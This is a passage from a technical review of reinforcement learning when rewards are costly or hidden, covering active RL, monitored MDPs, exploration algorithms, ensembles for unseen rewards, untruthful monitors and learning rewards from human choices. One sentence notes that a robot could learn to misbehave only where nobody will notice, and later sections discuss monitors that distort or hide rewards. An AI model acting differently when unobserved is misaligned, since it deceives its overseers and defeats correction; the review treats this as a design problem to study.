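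Krueger and colleagues estimated the value of knowing each reward separately, and let the agent pay for more observations where that value was higher. This worked better in the corridor than methods that treated all states alike. In a plain chain of ten states, the method collected more reward but spent so much on observations that it did worse overall. When the price was high, an agent that never observed rewards did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was already optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution that these tests were not a rigorous evaluation.

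In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) tried to solve the full planning problem by simulation. They started from an existing algorithm, BAMCP, which samples possible environments from the agent's belief and simulates possible futures in each. With unlimited simulations, BAMCP would find the best plan.

The agent rarely paid to look. On a problem with two machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time, and a price of 0.5 per look, it did little better than choosing at random. Looking is worthwhile only if the agent uses what it sees over many later rounds, but the simulations chose later actions with a crude policy that ignored what the agent had just seen. Looking therefore seemed useless in simulation, so the agent didn't look in reality either, and the crude policy never received the data it needed to improve.

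The improved version, BAMCP++, let the policy inside each simulation learn from simulated observations. It also averaged several simulations before deciding whether an option was worth exploring. With more than 15 rounds to play, its score was mostly close to that of an agent that knew the better machine from the start but had to pay for three looks. With exactly 15 rounds, looking was the better choice, but after 100,000 simulations the planner still rated it below not looking.

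On 25 random environments with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ averaged a total of 60.2. A simple agent that observed the reward the first few times it tried each action averaged 55.7, and one using the mind-changing rule averaged 48.5. The simple agent did better than BAMCP++ on longer tasks. In a ten-state environment with 50 attempts of five steps each, it scored 42.9 out of a possible 50, while BAMCP++ scored 32.9. BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations per decision as before, but a far larger tree of futures to search. The simple agent also had more time to benefit from its useful observations, which made up for some wasted ones.

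Schulze and Evans acknowledge that the comparison slightly favors the simple method, because they tuned its number of looks on similar environments, where all rewards were about equally noisy. If some rewards had been a thousand times noisier than others, no single number would have suited them all.

### Why a price slows learning

The classification of partial monitoring games shows more generally how much a price on observations matters. Ordinary slot-machine problems are in the "easy" class. Krueger and colleagues point out that charging for each observation moves them into the "hard" class, where worst-case regret grows faster.

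A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the average payouts of two machines differ by a small amount Δ. Telling the machines apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. If every pull shows its own payout, each pull of the worse machine loses only Δ on average, so finding out which is better loses about 1/Δ in total. If each observation has a fixed price c, finding out costs about c/Δ², which is much more when Δ is small. Never finding out could lose nΔ over n rounds.

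The worst case is the gap at which finding out and not finding out cost about the same:

Without a price: 1/Δ = nΔ, so regret is about √n

With a price: c/Δ² = nΔ, so regret is about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3)

Over a million rounds with c = 1, these growth rates give regrets of about 1,000 and 10,000. In a hopeless game, regret would be a fixed fraction of a million. A larger c raises the regret in the hard class but doesn't change how fast it grows with n. Algorithms that aim only for the best growth rate can therefore ignore c, but an agent with only a few hundred rounds has to take it into account.

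These rates describe the worst case, in which the difference between the options may be arbitrarily small. The watering robot's regret grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of T, because its gauge is always 80% accurate and one bed is always worth a full point more than the other.

### Information for its own sake

Since the exact value of information is so hard to compute, many programs use a substitute. They add a bonus to the reward whenever the agent learns something or encounters something new. One common choice is the information gain, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty:

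IG = H(θ) − E_o[ H(θ | o) ]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first reading of the 80% gauge gives 0.28 bits of information about which bed is valuable, and the second gives 0.18 bits. A robot with this bonus might therefore take the second reading, which has no value by itself, and then benefit from a third. In this case, the bonus partly makes up for short-sighted planning.

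But a bonus for learning about the world in general would also reward the robot for finding out the colour of the neighbour's gate, which has no effect on which bed to water. If red and green seem equally likely, the robot gains one bit from a single look, more than three times as much as from the first gauge reading.

Some exploration bonuses reward an agent even when it learns nothing. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from randomness that data can't remove. A bonus for prediction errors mixes the two, so an agent may keep returning to a place where the outcomes are random, long after it has learned the odds. They prove that bonuses based on information gain fade to zero as the agent becomes certain about how its environment and rewards work, so these bonuses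 stop distorting the task. In their setting the agent sees its rewards, but if the reward is hidden, the agent can only calculate the gain from its signals, and the result will be wrong if φ is wrong.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked what an agent would do if it maximised such bonuses perfectly. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting shows whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. If the agent plays with the display instead, it responds to buttons with random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows.

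Inspecting is more informative than playing. An agent that has inspected can use a random number generator to simulate what it would have seen on the display, as in Blackwell's garbling test. An agent that chose to play can't work out the inspection result, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring. Yet bonuses for rare observations (over a long enough run), surprising observations and control over future observations all favour playing. Bonuses for information gain favour inspecting if the agent values earlier gains more or has a fixed deadline.

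How a bonus measures learning also matters. In another example, the agent can either see four random bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain correctly favours the first option, by 4 bits to 3. A bonus equal to the total change in the agent's probabilities favours the second, because going from sixteen equally likely possibilities to one in a single step earns 1.875, while the three separate steps earn 1 each, for a total of 3.

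Viteri and colleagues also prove that undiscounted total information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. This is useful when the agent doesn't know what task it will face. But it doesn't solve the problem of the gate, because their standard counts all information about the world as worth having.

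### A maze with a cue

Active inference, a theory of behaviour with roots in neuroscience, puts the drive for information directly into the agent's objective. The agent favours plans with low expected free energy, G. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write it in a form equivalent to

G = −(information gain + utility)

where utility is high for observations that the agent prefers. Their example is a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm and a loss in the other. A cue in a separate location shows which arm has the reward. The agent has two moves, and once it enters an arm it has to stay there.

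In their example, the next move scores about 1.39 if the agent goes to the cue, 1.14 if it enters an arm and 0.69 if it stays in the centre. (These scores use natural logarithms and leave out a constant that is the same for every move.) Half of the cue's score comes from information. The agent also learns where the reward was by entering an arm, but by then it can't leave.

An agent that planned over its beliefs would go to the cue without any bonus. Suppose the reward is worth 1, the loss −1 and everything else 0, and that signals in the arms are right 98% of the time, as in the example. The expected value of entering an arm at random is 0, compared with 0.96 for going to the cue and then entering the arm it indicates. The bonus is useful in the active inference version because each plan is a fixed sequence of moves, such as "cue, then left arm", and its score doesn't account for the agent's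 ability to change its plan after seeing the cue.

The information term doesn't guarantee wide exploration either. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), active inference agents planned over their beliefs on a small grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by going there. The active inference agents mostly stayed around one source, where they could eat and keep their knowledge of that source up to date. Agents designed to keep as many future paths open as possible moved between the two sources when they had enough energy.

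Seeking information can still be a good strategy if the information is relevant. Barendregt and colleagues compared two strategies for deciding when their simulated animal, faced with two food patches, should stop gathering evidence. One maximised expected reward, and the other maximised information about which patch was better. The information-maximising strategy earned slightly less on average, but its results were more consistent. The only hidden fact was which patch was better, so everything the animal learned was relevant to its choice.

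## How does an agent learn which states reveal the reward?

An agent that knows information is worth having must still learn where to find it. Suppose the watering robot comes across an unfamiliar measuring station that labels any flower bed "good" or "poor". The station is either informative, with an accuracy of 0.9, or inert, with an accuracy of 0.5, and the robot considers both equally likely. The robot can get evidence about which kind it is by measuring a bed whose worth it already knows.

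If the station labels that bed correctly, the probability that the station is informative rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. If this first label is wrong, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. After three correct labels, the probability is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) = 0.85.

| Labels on the known bed | Probability that the station is informative | Chance that its next label is right |
|---|---|---|
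| None yet | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One correct | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Three correct | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| One wrong | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Three correct, one wrong | 0.54 | 0.72 |

A wrong label is stronger evidence than a correct one because an informative station is rarely wrong, while an inert one is right half the time. A correct label multiplies the odds that the station is informative by 1.8, and a wrong one divides them by 5, so it takes three correct labels to make up for one wrong one.

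As with the gauge, a single label on an unfamiliar bed would give the robot no evidence about the station itself. Most research on finding revealing states removes this difficulty by assuming that the agent gets a blank when an observation fails, so it can tell whether a state shows the reward. The agent still has to decide where to look, how long to keep looking, and what to assume about rewards it has never seen.

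### The monitored MDP

Parisi and colleagues' monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, links two decision processes, the environment and the monitor. Each has its own states, actions, transition rules and rewards. For the household robot, the environment state might include where the robot is and whether the floor is wet, while the monitor state might include whether the owner is at home and which sensors are on. At each step, the robot sees both states and chooses a joint action, which combines an environment action, such as mopping, with a monitor action, such as calling the owner over.

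Each joint action produces two rewards. The agent always sees the monitor reward, which often represents a penalty for being watched. The environment reward passes through the monitor function φ, which gives the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥ ("unobserved"). The true reward is the sum of the two, and the agent's goal is to maximise its discounted total, including every environment reward it didn't see.

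The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment, so seeing a reward may take a single request or a long series of steps, such as walking to a switch and pressing it. But the monitor's state doesn't affect the environment reward. If the robot learns while its owner is watching that spilling water is bad, it can conclude that spilling water is equally bad when the owner is out. If the designers merged the environment and the monitor into one state, the robot would have to learn about these two situations separately.

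Designers might instead treat the owner's complaint on returning home as a delayed reward, but Parisi and colleagues point out that the floor may dry before then, or the robot may learn to spill water only where nobody will notice.

The results below also assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true environment reward or ⊥.

### What to do with a blank

Many reinforcement learning programs store a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. It estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. A common method, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every step:

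Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. After a blank, part of r is missing.

Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling unseen rewards on a grid of nine cells. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 10 for stepping on a penalty cell, and lost 0.2 each time it asked to see its reward. An agent that counted every unseen reward as zero walked straight through the penalty cells without asking, because the loss of 10 then counted as 0. It asked only when it reached the goal, where asking raised the reward it recorded from 0 to 0.8. The plant-watering robot that never stopped asking to be watched made the same mistake, but the mistake did much less harm there.

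An agent that skips the update after a blank learns only from the steps on which it is watched, and in these tests it ended up asking to be watched at every step. In another version of the grid, the agent could not ask and instead pressed a button that switched the monitor on or off, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step the monitor was on. The agent walked to the goal if the monitor started on, but moved at random if it started off, because it had never updated its estimates for when the monitor was off.

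They also tried keeping separate Q estimates for the two kinds of reward and choosing the action with the highest sum. This worked when the agent could ask directly. In one corner of the button grid, though, the environment estimate was highest for going down, which avoided the penalties, and the monitor estimate was highest for going right, which finished quickly, but their sum was highest for walking into a wall.

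In the method that worked in all the grids, the agent kept a running average of the rewards it saw for each environment state and action, and used that average whenever it got a blank. The averages don't depend on the monitor's state, so what the agent learns with the monitor on also applies when the monitor is off. In 100 runs on each grid, this agent always found the best policy within 10,000 steps.

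Parisi and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the best policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent can get from any joint state to any other, and every environment reward is visible in at least one monitor situation. The agent must also keep trying every action while relying more and more on its estimates. In their tests, an agent that always saw its reward learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

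### When some rewards never appear

If some rewards never appear, several monitored MDPs may be indistinguishable, meaning that any given policy would produce the same observations with the same probabilities in each. As in the earlier test for harmless ambiguity, a monitored MDP is solvable if a single policy is optimal in it and in every MDP indistinguishable from it, and unsolvable otherwise.

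An unsolvable problem is also hopeless if it is indistinguishable from every other monitored MDP with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. This happens if the monitor never shows anything. "Hopeless" has a broader meaning in partial monitoring.

In many unsolvable problems, the agent can still learn a lot. Suppose a grid has a visible reward of 1 at the goal and one cell whose reward the agent never sees. The agent can't learn whether to cross that cell, but it can learn that walking around it to the goal is better than standing still.

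For such problems, Parisi and colleagues suggested choosing the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over m′ of E(total reward | π, m′) ]

Here m′ ranges over all monitored MDPs that are indistinguishable from the real one. A policy that achieves this maximum is called minimax-optimal. To find one, the agent assumes that every reward it can never see has the lowest possible value. If it can see every reward, only one m′ is left, and the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy.

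Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with an agent that has three options. One leads to gold bars and another to a snake. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees which. A minimax-optimal agent takes the gold. In the paper's experiments the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. The choice seems sensible with those values, since an agent maximising expected reward would also take the gold unless it was at least 92% sure of the treasure.

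But minimax-optimal behaviour ignores how likely the worst case is and how much the agent might gain. If the lowest possible reward were 0 instead of −10, the agent would still take the gold, giving up a possible gain of 0.9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1. Minimising worst-case regret would lead to the opposite choice, because regret also counts missed gains.

### Why optimism gets stuck

An agent shouldn't assume the worst about a reward until it has seriously tried to observe it. The standard way to explore is to be optimistic, which means starting with high estimates for everything and going wherever the estimate is highest. Either the reward is as high as estimated, or the estimate falls and the agent tries somewhere else.

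Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, use a corridor to show how this fails when rewards can be invisible. A small coin lies next to the agent's starting point and a large coin lies at the far end. Pushing a button makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

An optimistic agent begins with equally high estimates for both coins, so it goes to the nearer one. No number appears, so its estimate stays high and it goes back to the same coin. It doesn't push the button either, because it knows that pushing reduces its reward and it already expects the coins to be valuable. It can repeat this forever without learning anything.

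Adding visible rewards elsewhere doesn't necessarily help. If every empty cell gave a visible penalty that grew with its distance from the large coin, the small coin would still look better, because the agent could reach it sooner and stop collecting penalties. Agents that act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their belief can also fail, because no hypothesis about the coins makes pushing the button part of the best policy.

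Planning over beliefs would handle the button correctly but is too expensive in most problems, so Parisi and colleagues looked for a simpler rule.

### Exploring without looking at the reward

The method in *Beyond Optimism*, directed exploration, keeps exploration separate from the agent's estimates of reward. At each step t, the agent finds the joint state and action it has tried least often and calculates

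log t / N

where N is the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result is above a threshold, the agent sets off to try the pair again. Otherwise it follows the best policy it has found so far. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, the agent aims for about 9 tries of every pair by step 10,000 and 14 by step 1,000,000. The target keeps rising, but so slowly that exploring takes up less and less of the agent's time.

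The agent also needs to know how to reach its target. For each pair, it learns a successor function, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to that pair from wherever the agent is now. It can learn this by Q-learning with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for anything else. The agent can always see this reward, so it can keep learning when the monitor returns a blank. In the corridor, the agent treats pushing the button like any other action it hasn't tried often enough, so it will eventually push it, and will also visit the coins while the monitor is on.

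Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent using this rule tries every pair infinitely often while the share of its time spent exploring shrinks to zero. If it can reach any target within D steps on average, the expected share by step t is less than

(|S| × |A| × D / t) × (log t / threshold + 1)

where |S| × |A| is the number of pairs. For 100 pairs, a D of 20 and a threshold of 1, the limit is 3% after a million steps. After 10,000 steps it is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing that early.

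They tested the method on small grids and a river-swimming task, with several kinds of monitor. One hid half of the nonzero rewards at random, while others required the agent to make a request, which carried a penalty, or use a button. Another offered a choice of experts, only one of whom was available at a time. The hardest required a sequence of penalized actions, and any mistake sent the agent back to the beginning. Of the six methods tested, only directed exploration found the best policy in the vast majority of its 100 runs for every combination of task and monitor. All six used the same kind of reward table to estimate hidden rewards, so the differences in results came from how they explored.

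Plain optimism worked very well when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results. Hiding rewards at random was enough to make the agent settle on worse policies, even though it faced no penalty for observing them and had no button to find.

The main disadvantage of directed exploration is that it treats every state-action pair as equally worth visiting. A grid with 25 cells and 5 actions has 125 pairs. Adding a monitor with 4 experts and 5 monitor actions raises this to 2,500 joint pairs, and the agent has to keep returning to all of them, including many where it can't observe a reward. The method also has no rule for rewards the agent never observes, so their entries in the reward table keep their random initial values, and the agent acts as if those values were correct.

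### Pessimism, with a second learner to correct it

Kazemipour and colleagues designed an algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, to deal with both problems. It extends model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), which Strehl and Littman published in 2008. MBIE-EB estimates rewards and transition probabilities from experience, adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward of each state and action, and plans as if the increased rewards were the true ones. N is again the number of tries, and β scales the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, halving each time N quadruples.

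In a monitored MDP, the agent learns about the environment reward, the monitor reward and the transitions at different speeds. The new algorithm therefore gives each its own bonus. It values a joint state and action at

R_e + β_e/√N_e + R_m + β_m/√N_m + β/√N

Here R_e and R_m are the average environment and monitor rewards so far. N_e counts how often the agent has seen the environment reward for that environment state and action, whatever the monitor was doing. N_m counts how often it has tried the monitor action in that monitor state, and N counts how often it has tried the joint action in that joint state. After the household robot has seen the penalty for spilling water one time, it is less uncertain about spills in every monitor state.

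An agent using this version would keep seeking rewards that never appear, because N_e stays at zero for those rewards and their bonus never shrinks. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore replace the first two terms with the lowest possible environment reward whenever N_e is zero.

Pessimism causes the opposite problem. At the start the agent hasn't seen any environment rewards, so it might avoid a good state only because it hasn't yet looked at the reward there. To prevent this, a second learner takes control in some episodes, which the paper calls "observe" episodes, and looks for rewards the agent has never seen, regardless of how good they might be.

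If it has tried a joint pair n times and never seen the reward, it estimates the highest plausible chance that the next try will show it:

1 − e^(−b/n)

The constant b determines what counts as plausible. With b = 3, the formula gives the highest chance of seeing the reward that would still produce n blanks in a row about 5% of the time. This is 0.95 after one blank, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent has less and less incentive to revisit places where the reward stays hidden. A further bonus encourages it to try joint pairs that it has rarely tried.

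The estimate never reaches zero, because no finite number of blanks can prove that a reward is invisible. An agent therefore can't be certain that a problem is unsolvable from trying to solve it. The algorithm keeps searching, but less often. The number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With natural logarithms, that means about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and 14 of the first million.

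Kazemipour and colleagues proved the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. For suitable settings, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

|S| × |A| × H / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors, including the effect of δ. H is the length of the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing an environment reward. If the hardest visible reward to observe becomes ten times rarer, the bound becomes ten times larger. They also show, in a simpler problem without changing states, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

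The bound is far too loose to predict learning times. With a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by 10 billion. It is still useful because it shows that the number of poor decisions is finite, and how that number grows, even when some rewards never appear.

In one grid experiment, the agent tried to reach a treasure chest while avoiding a snake and a group of cells whose rewards were never visible. It could press a button to turn on the monitor, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. With Monitored MBIE-EB, the agent learned to avoid the unseen cells and reach the treasure. An agent using directed exploration started with random guesses about those cells and kept walking into them. When the active monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, Monitored MBIE-EB learned more slowly but still found the minimax-optimal policy.

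Knowing how the monitor works also helps. In the 5% version, an agent that started with an accurate model of the monitor needed 30% fewer steps on average. It already knew which rewards it could see, under what conditions and how often, so it had to learn only about the environment. A designer who installed the sensors may be able to provide this information easily.

Kazemipour and colleagues also ran both methods on 48 benchmarks, which combine the environments and monitors from the earlier work on directed exploration. Monitored MBIE-EB did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. They tuned its settings by hand for each environment, so it might do worse on a new problem.

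The grid with the unseen cells also favoured the pessimistic agent, because the true reward in those cells was −10, exactly what the agent assumed. If some of them had contained a high reward, the agent would still have avoided them and missed it. When directed exploration also started with pessimistic guesses, it could learn to avoid the unseen cells too, but it still struggled with monitors that had many states and actions.

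### From watched plants to unwatched ones

All of these methods store a separate entry for each state and action, so an agent can't apply what it learns about one plant to a similar plant elsewhere. The methods also work only when there are few enough states and actions to list. The plant-watering environment that Mohammedalamen and Bowling built is only a ten-by-ten grid with eight plants, but it has about 4.4 × 10²¹ states.

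Each plant is fully dry, partly dry or wet. The robot earns 1 for watering a plant that is fully or partly dry, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. At each step, a random plant has a 5% chance of becoming one level drier. The robot uses a learned reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward from the environment state and action, instead of a table of average rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained the network only on rewards that the robot saw. They then used its predictions to train a second network to estimate Q.

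In one test, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, and the robot could not change this. The problem is unsolvable by the earlier definition, because nothing the robot can observe rules out a world in which watering plants in the right half is harmful. A minimax-optimal robot would assume a reward of −1 for everything it did on the right, so it would have no reason to enter. The trained robot watered plants on both sides and earned about the same reward on each.

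To measure how well the predictions carried over, Mohammedalamen and Bowling divided the average squared error for unseen rewards by that for seen ones. A ratio near 1 means the network predicts both about equally well. A much higher ratio indicates overgeneralisation, in which the network wrongly extends what it has learned to unfamiliar cases. In the half-monitored room, the ratio was 1.004.

They then added four cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus lost 1 point, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, and the ratio rose to about 2 billion. This number exaggerates the damage because the ratio divides by the error for seen rewards, which was close to zero, and this makes the result unstable. The margin of error was more than 30,000 times the ratio. The robot's watering of the cacti is clearer evidence of the problem.

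The network could distinguish cacti from plants because its input encoded them differently, but its training data gave no evidence that the difference mattered. In the half-monitored room, the network did well because it treated plants on the right like those on the left. The same tendency to extend familiar rewards to similar objects caused errors with the cacti. Training more accurately on the left half wouldn't have fixed these errors, because the rewards observed there provided no information about cacti.

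### Using disagreement as a warning

Mohammedalamen and Bowling replace the single reward model with an ensemble of 500 networks, whose predictions should differ most for unfamiliar plants. To estimate an action's value, they repeatedly draw N networks at random and average the k lowest predictions, then average the results across draws.

Suppose eight of ten networks predict a reward of 1 for watering a strange plant and the other two predict −1. The average of all ten predictions is 0.6, the average of the lowest five is 0.2, and the lowest is −1. If doing nothing is worth 0, a robot using the "5-of-10" rule will water the plant, while one using the "1-of-10" rule will leave it alone.

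Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested these rules in a simulated botanical garden. The monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti, so this time the networks could learn what happens when the robot waters a cactus. The unmonitored half also had five new types of plant. A robot using a single reward model watered one of these types about 4.0 times per episode, but watered ordinary plants in the monitored half 3.3 times. They suggest that the network treated the new type as a "super-plant" because its numerical code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus.

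The robot watered this type about 80% less often with the 5-of-10 rule and about 81% less often with the 1-of-10 rule. Both robots watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model robot did, by 29% or 30% in the monitored half and 16% or 17% in the other half. One likely reason is that a group of networks usually predicts more accurately than one. Some of the caution also seems to come from combining networks, since even a robot that averaged all ten predictions watered the unfamiliar plants less.

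This approach avoids a weakness of minimax-optimal behaviour. A robot that assumes the worst about every unseen reward would stop watering the ordinary plants in the unmonitored half, but the cautious robot kept watering them. However, the cautious robot has no minimax guarantee, because all 500 networks might be wrong in the same way.

The botanical garden was probably an easier test than the room with the unseen cacti. Its networks had been trained on one kind of vegetation that needed water and another that didn't, which made their predictions more likely to differ for new types. If every plant in the monitored half had needed water, the networks might all have predicted that anything resembling a plant does. The comparison also counted only how often the robots watered unfamiliar plants, so it measured their caution but not whether that caution helped.

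### What if the monitor can lie?

These guarantees depend on a truthful monitor. Kazemipour and colleagues assume truthfulness because otherwise the monitor could show any number, including 0 every time. Even a small, well-intended change to the numbers can mislead the agent. Many programs limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1 to make training easier, and Parisi and colleagues point out that a monitor that did this could hide important differences. It would show a loss of 10 as a loss of 1. Suppose a shortcut through a penalty cell saves six steps, and the monitor subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward at each step. The agent will think the shortcut loses 1 and saves 1.2, when it actually loses 10.

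As the agent repeatedly sees the same false reward, its exploration bonus shrinks and it becomes more confident in the wrong number. False readings can also switch off the agent's caution, because Monitored MBIE-EB assumes the worst only while N_e is zero. If an unseen cell is truly worth −10 and a broken sensor reports 1, a single reading replaces the estimate of −10 with 1 plus a bonus. If the sensor had reported nothing, the agent would have stayed away. In its observe episodes, the agent also looks for states where a number will appear, whether or not the number is right. A broken camera that always reports something would meet this goal sooner than an honest owner who comments on one action in twenty.

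Parisi and colleagues note that the rewards a monitor shows may not all need to be true, since some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, leave the best policy unchanged. For other errors, they suggest that the agent might need to keep a belief about the reward instead of a running average. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial monitors to future work.

Separating the environment from the monitor could help expose some false reports. The environment reward for a spill doesn't depend on who is watching, so a truthful owner and an accurate camera must report the same average. If the owner reports −1 and the camera reports 1, at least one of them is wrong. An agent that pooled equal numbers of their reports would get an average of 0 and miss the conflict, so it would have to keep a separate average for each monitor state. It would then need a trusted source or enough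 independent ones to settle the disagreement, as with decoupled feedback.

To detect an error that all the sources share, such as limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the agent still needs a case where it already knows the true reward. If the designers have told the robot that a certain spill is worth −10, a single report of −1 shows that the monitor is not truthful.

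## What changes when the evidence comes from a person?

Unlike a camera, a person reacts to what the robot does, and the reaction depends on what the person wants. The robot's owner may push it away from a flower bed, tell it to stop, praise it or leave it alone. To learn from these reactions, the robot needs an observation model φ that describes how the owner's wishes lead to the owner's behaviour.

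### Choices as evidence

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating nearly every reaction a person has as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a person compares two videos of a robot and picks the better one. Often they are implicit, as when a person who could switch a robot off chooses between doing so and leaving it running.

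The reward depends on what the robot does, so the model first translates each option into robot behaviour. "Off" becomes what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" becomes whatever the robot was about to do. The person then picks option c with probability

P(c | θ, φ) = exp(β × R(c, θ)) / Σ_c′ exp(β × R(c′, θ))

R(c, θ) is the total true reward of the behaviour that c leads to if θ is correct. The sum covers every option. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. People who choose this way are called noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational after a similar formula in physics.

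Suppose β is 1.39. An owner choosing between two beds whose values differ by 1 point then picks the better one 80% of the time, which matches the gauge's accuracy. The gauge stays 80% accurate however much the beds differ in value, but the owner becomes more accurate as the difference grows. Each extra point multiplies the odds of picking the better bed by 4, so with a 3-point difference the owner picks it 98.5% of the time.

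Now suppose the robot sets off towards bed A, and its owner can either push it towards bed B or leave it alone. The robot considers three hypotheses, and in each the other bed is worth 0.

| | At the start | Chance of a push | After a push | After no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed A is worth 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Bed B is worth 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Bed B is worth 3 | 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

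A push raises the probability that bed B is better from 0.50 to 0.82, and slightly favours the hypothesis that the difference is large. Doing nothing is also evidence, and raises the probability that bed A is better to 0.88. That update is right only if the owner could have intervened. If the owner was out of reach, the probability should have stayed at 0.50. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot can't observe an implicit set of options, so it may get the set wrong and draw the wrong conclusion.

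The set of options determines what a choice can reveal. Suppose a person compares two routes to the same destination, one of them across a rug. Their answer shows whether they mind crossing the rug, but not how much they value the destination. A demonstration gives evidence about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

The robot learns how much the owner cares from how often the owner makes mistakes. An owner who pushes the robot to bed B 80% of the time probably cares less about the difference between the beds than one who does so 98.5% of the time. A perfectly rational owner would push it there every time, however little they cared about the difference, so the robot would learn which bed was better but not by how much.

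Even the owner's mistakes don't reveal the scale of the rewards. Only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β gives the same choice probabilities. The robot therefore can't distinguish a careful owner with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. This doesn't affect its choice between the beds, but it matters when the robot has to weigh the beds against a known penalty, such as 0.2 for interrupting its owner.

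### Praise, instructions and explanations

Words fit the same scheme, but the robot first has to work out what they refer to. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three cases. "Good job" is about what the robot just did. "You should have gone to the living room" is about something it could have done instead. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is about a feature of the world, and applies to any plan that involves the kitchen.

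Their method gives each message a positive or negative score for its tone and finds the features it refers to. It then uses Bayesian linear regression to find values for those features that would explain the scores. If the robot collects two pink squares and hears "good job", the estimated value of pink squares goes up.

One study paired 208 participants in a game to see how people teach. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without seeing what they were worth, and the other could see the values and send messages. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of episodes and descriptions of features in 34%. Instructions appeared in only 6%, so a program built only for commands would have missed most of the teaching. Teachers mostly began with descriptions and moved to praise as the learners improved.

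When Sumers and colleagues replaced the human learners with programs, all three programs learned from the messages. The best one, which also made assumptions about what teachers tend to leave unsaid, came close to human performance. The human learners had an advantage, though, because they saw their score after each round.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose the robot believes its owner picks the better bed 80% of the time, but the real figure is 60%. After the owner has chosen bed A three more times than bed B, the robot calculates a 98.5% probability that bed A is better, when the correct probability is 77%. Underrating the owner is less dangerous, since the robot then learns slowly and asks more questions than it needs to.

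Lang and colleagues point to a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that the robot cannot also learn φ from the owner's behaviour without further assumptions. An owner who always pushes the robot to bed B may want bed B and choose well, or want bed A and choose badly. As with the inverted gauge, seeing more pushes won't help the robot tell which is true.

People also differ from the formula in ways that no single value of β can capture. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses from a plan in the video game Minecraft, then compared eight computer models of how people build. One of the models approximated noisy rationality. After three minutes, it had completed 79% of a house on average, while people had completed 25%. It also predicted people's next moves very poorly. If the published scores use natural logarithms, it typically assigned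 a probability of about 1 in 200,000 to the move a person made, while the best model trained to imitate people assigned about 1 in 7.

The imitators had the opposite weakness. Their small errors built up, and they finished less of the house than people did. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. They predicted moves nearly as well as the pure imitators and built at about the same speed as people.

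### Mistaking means for ends

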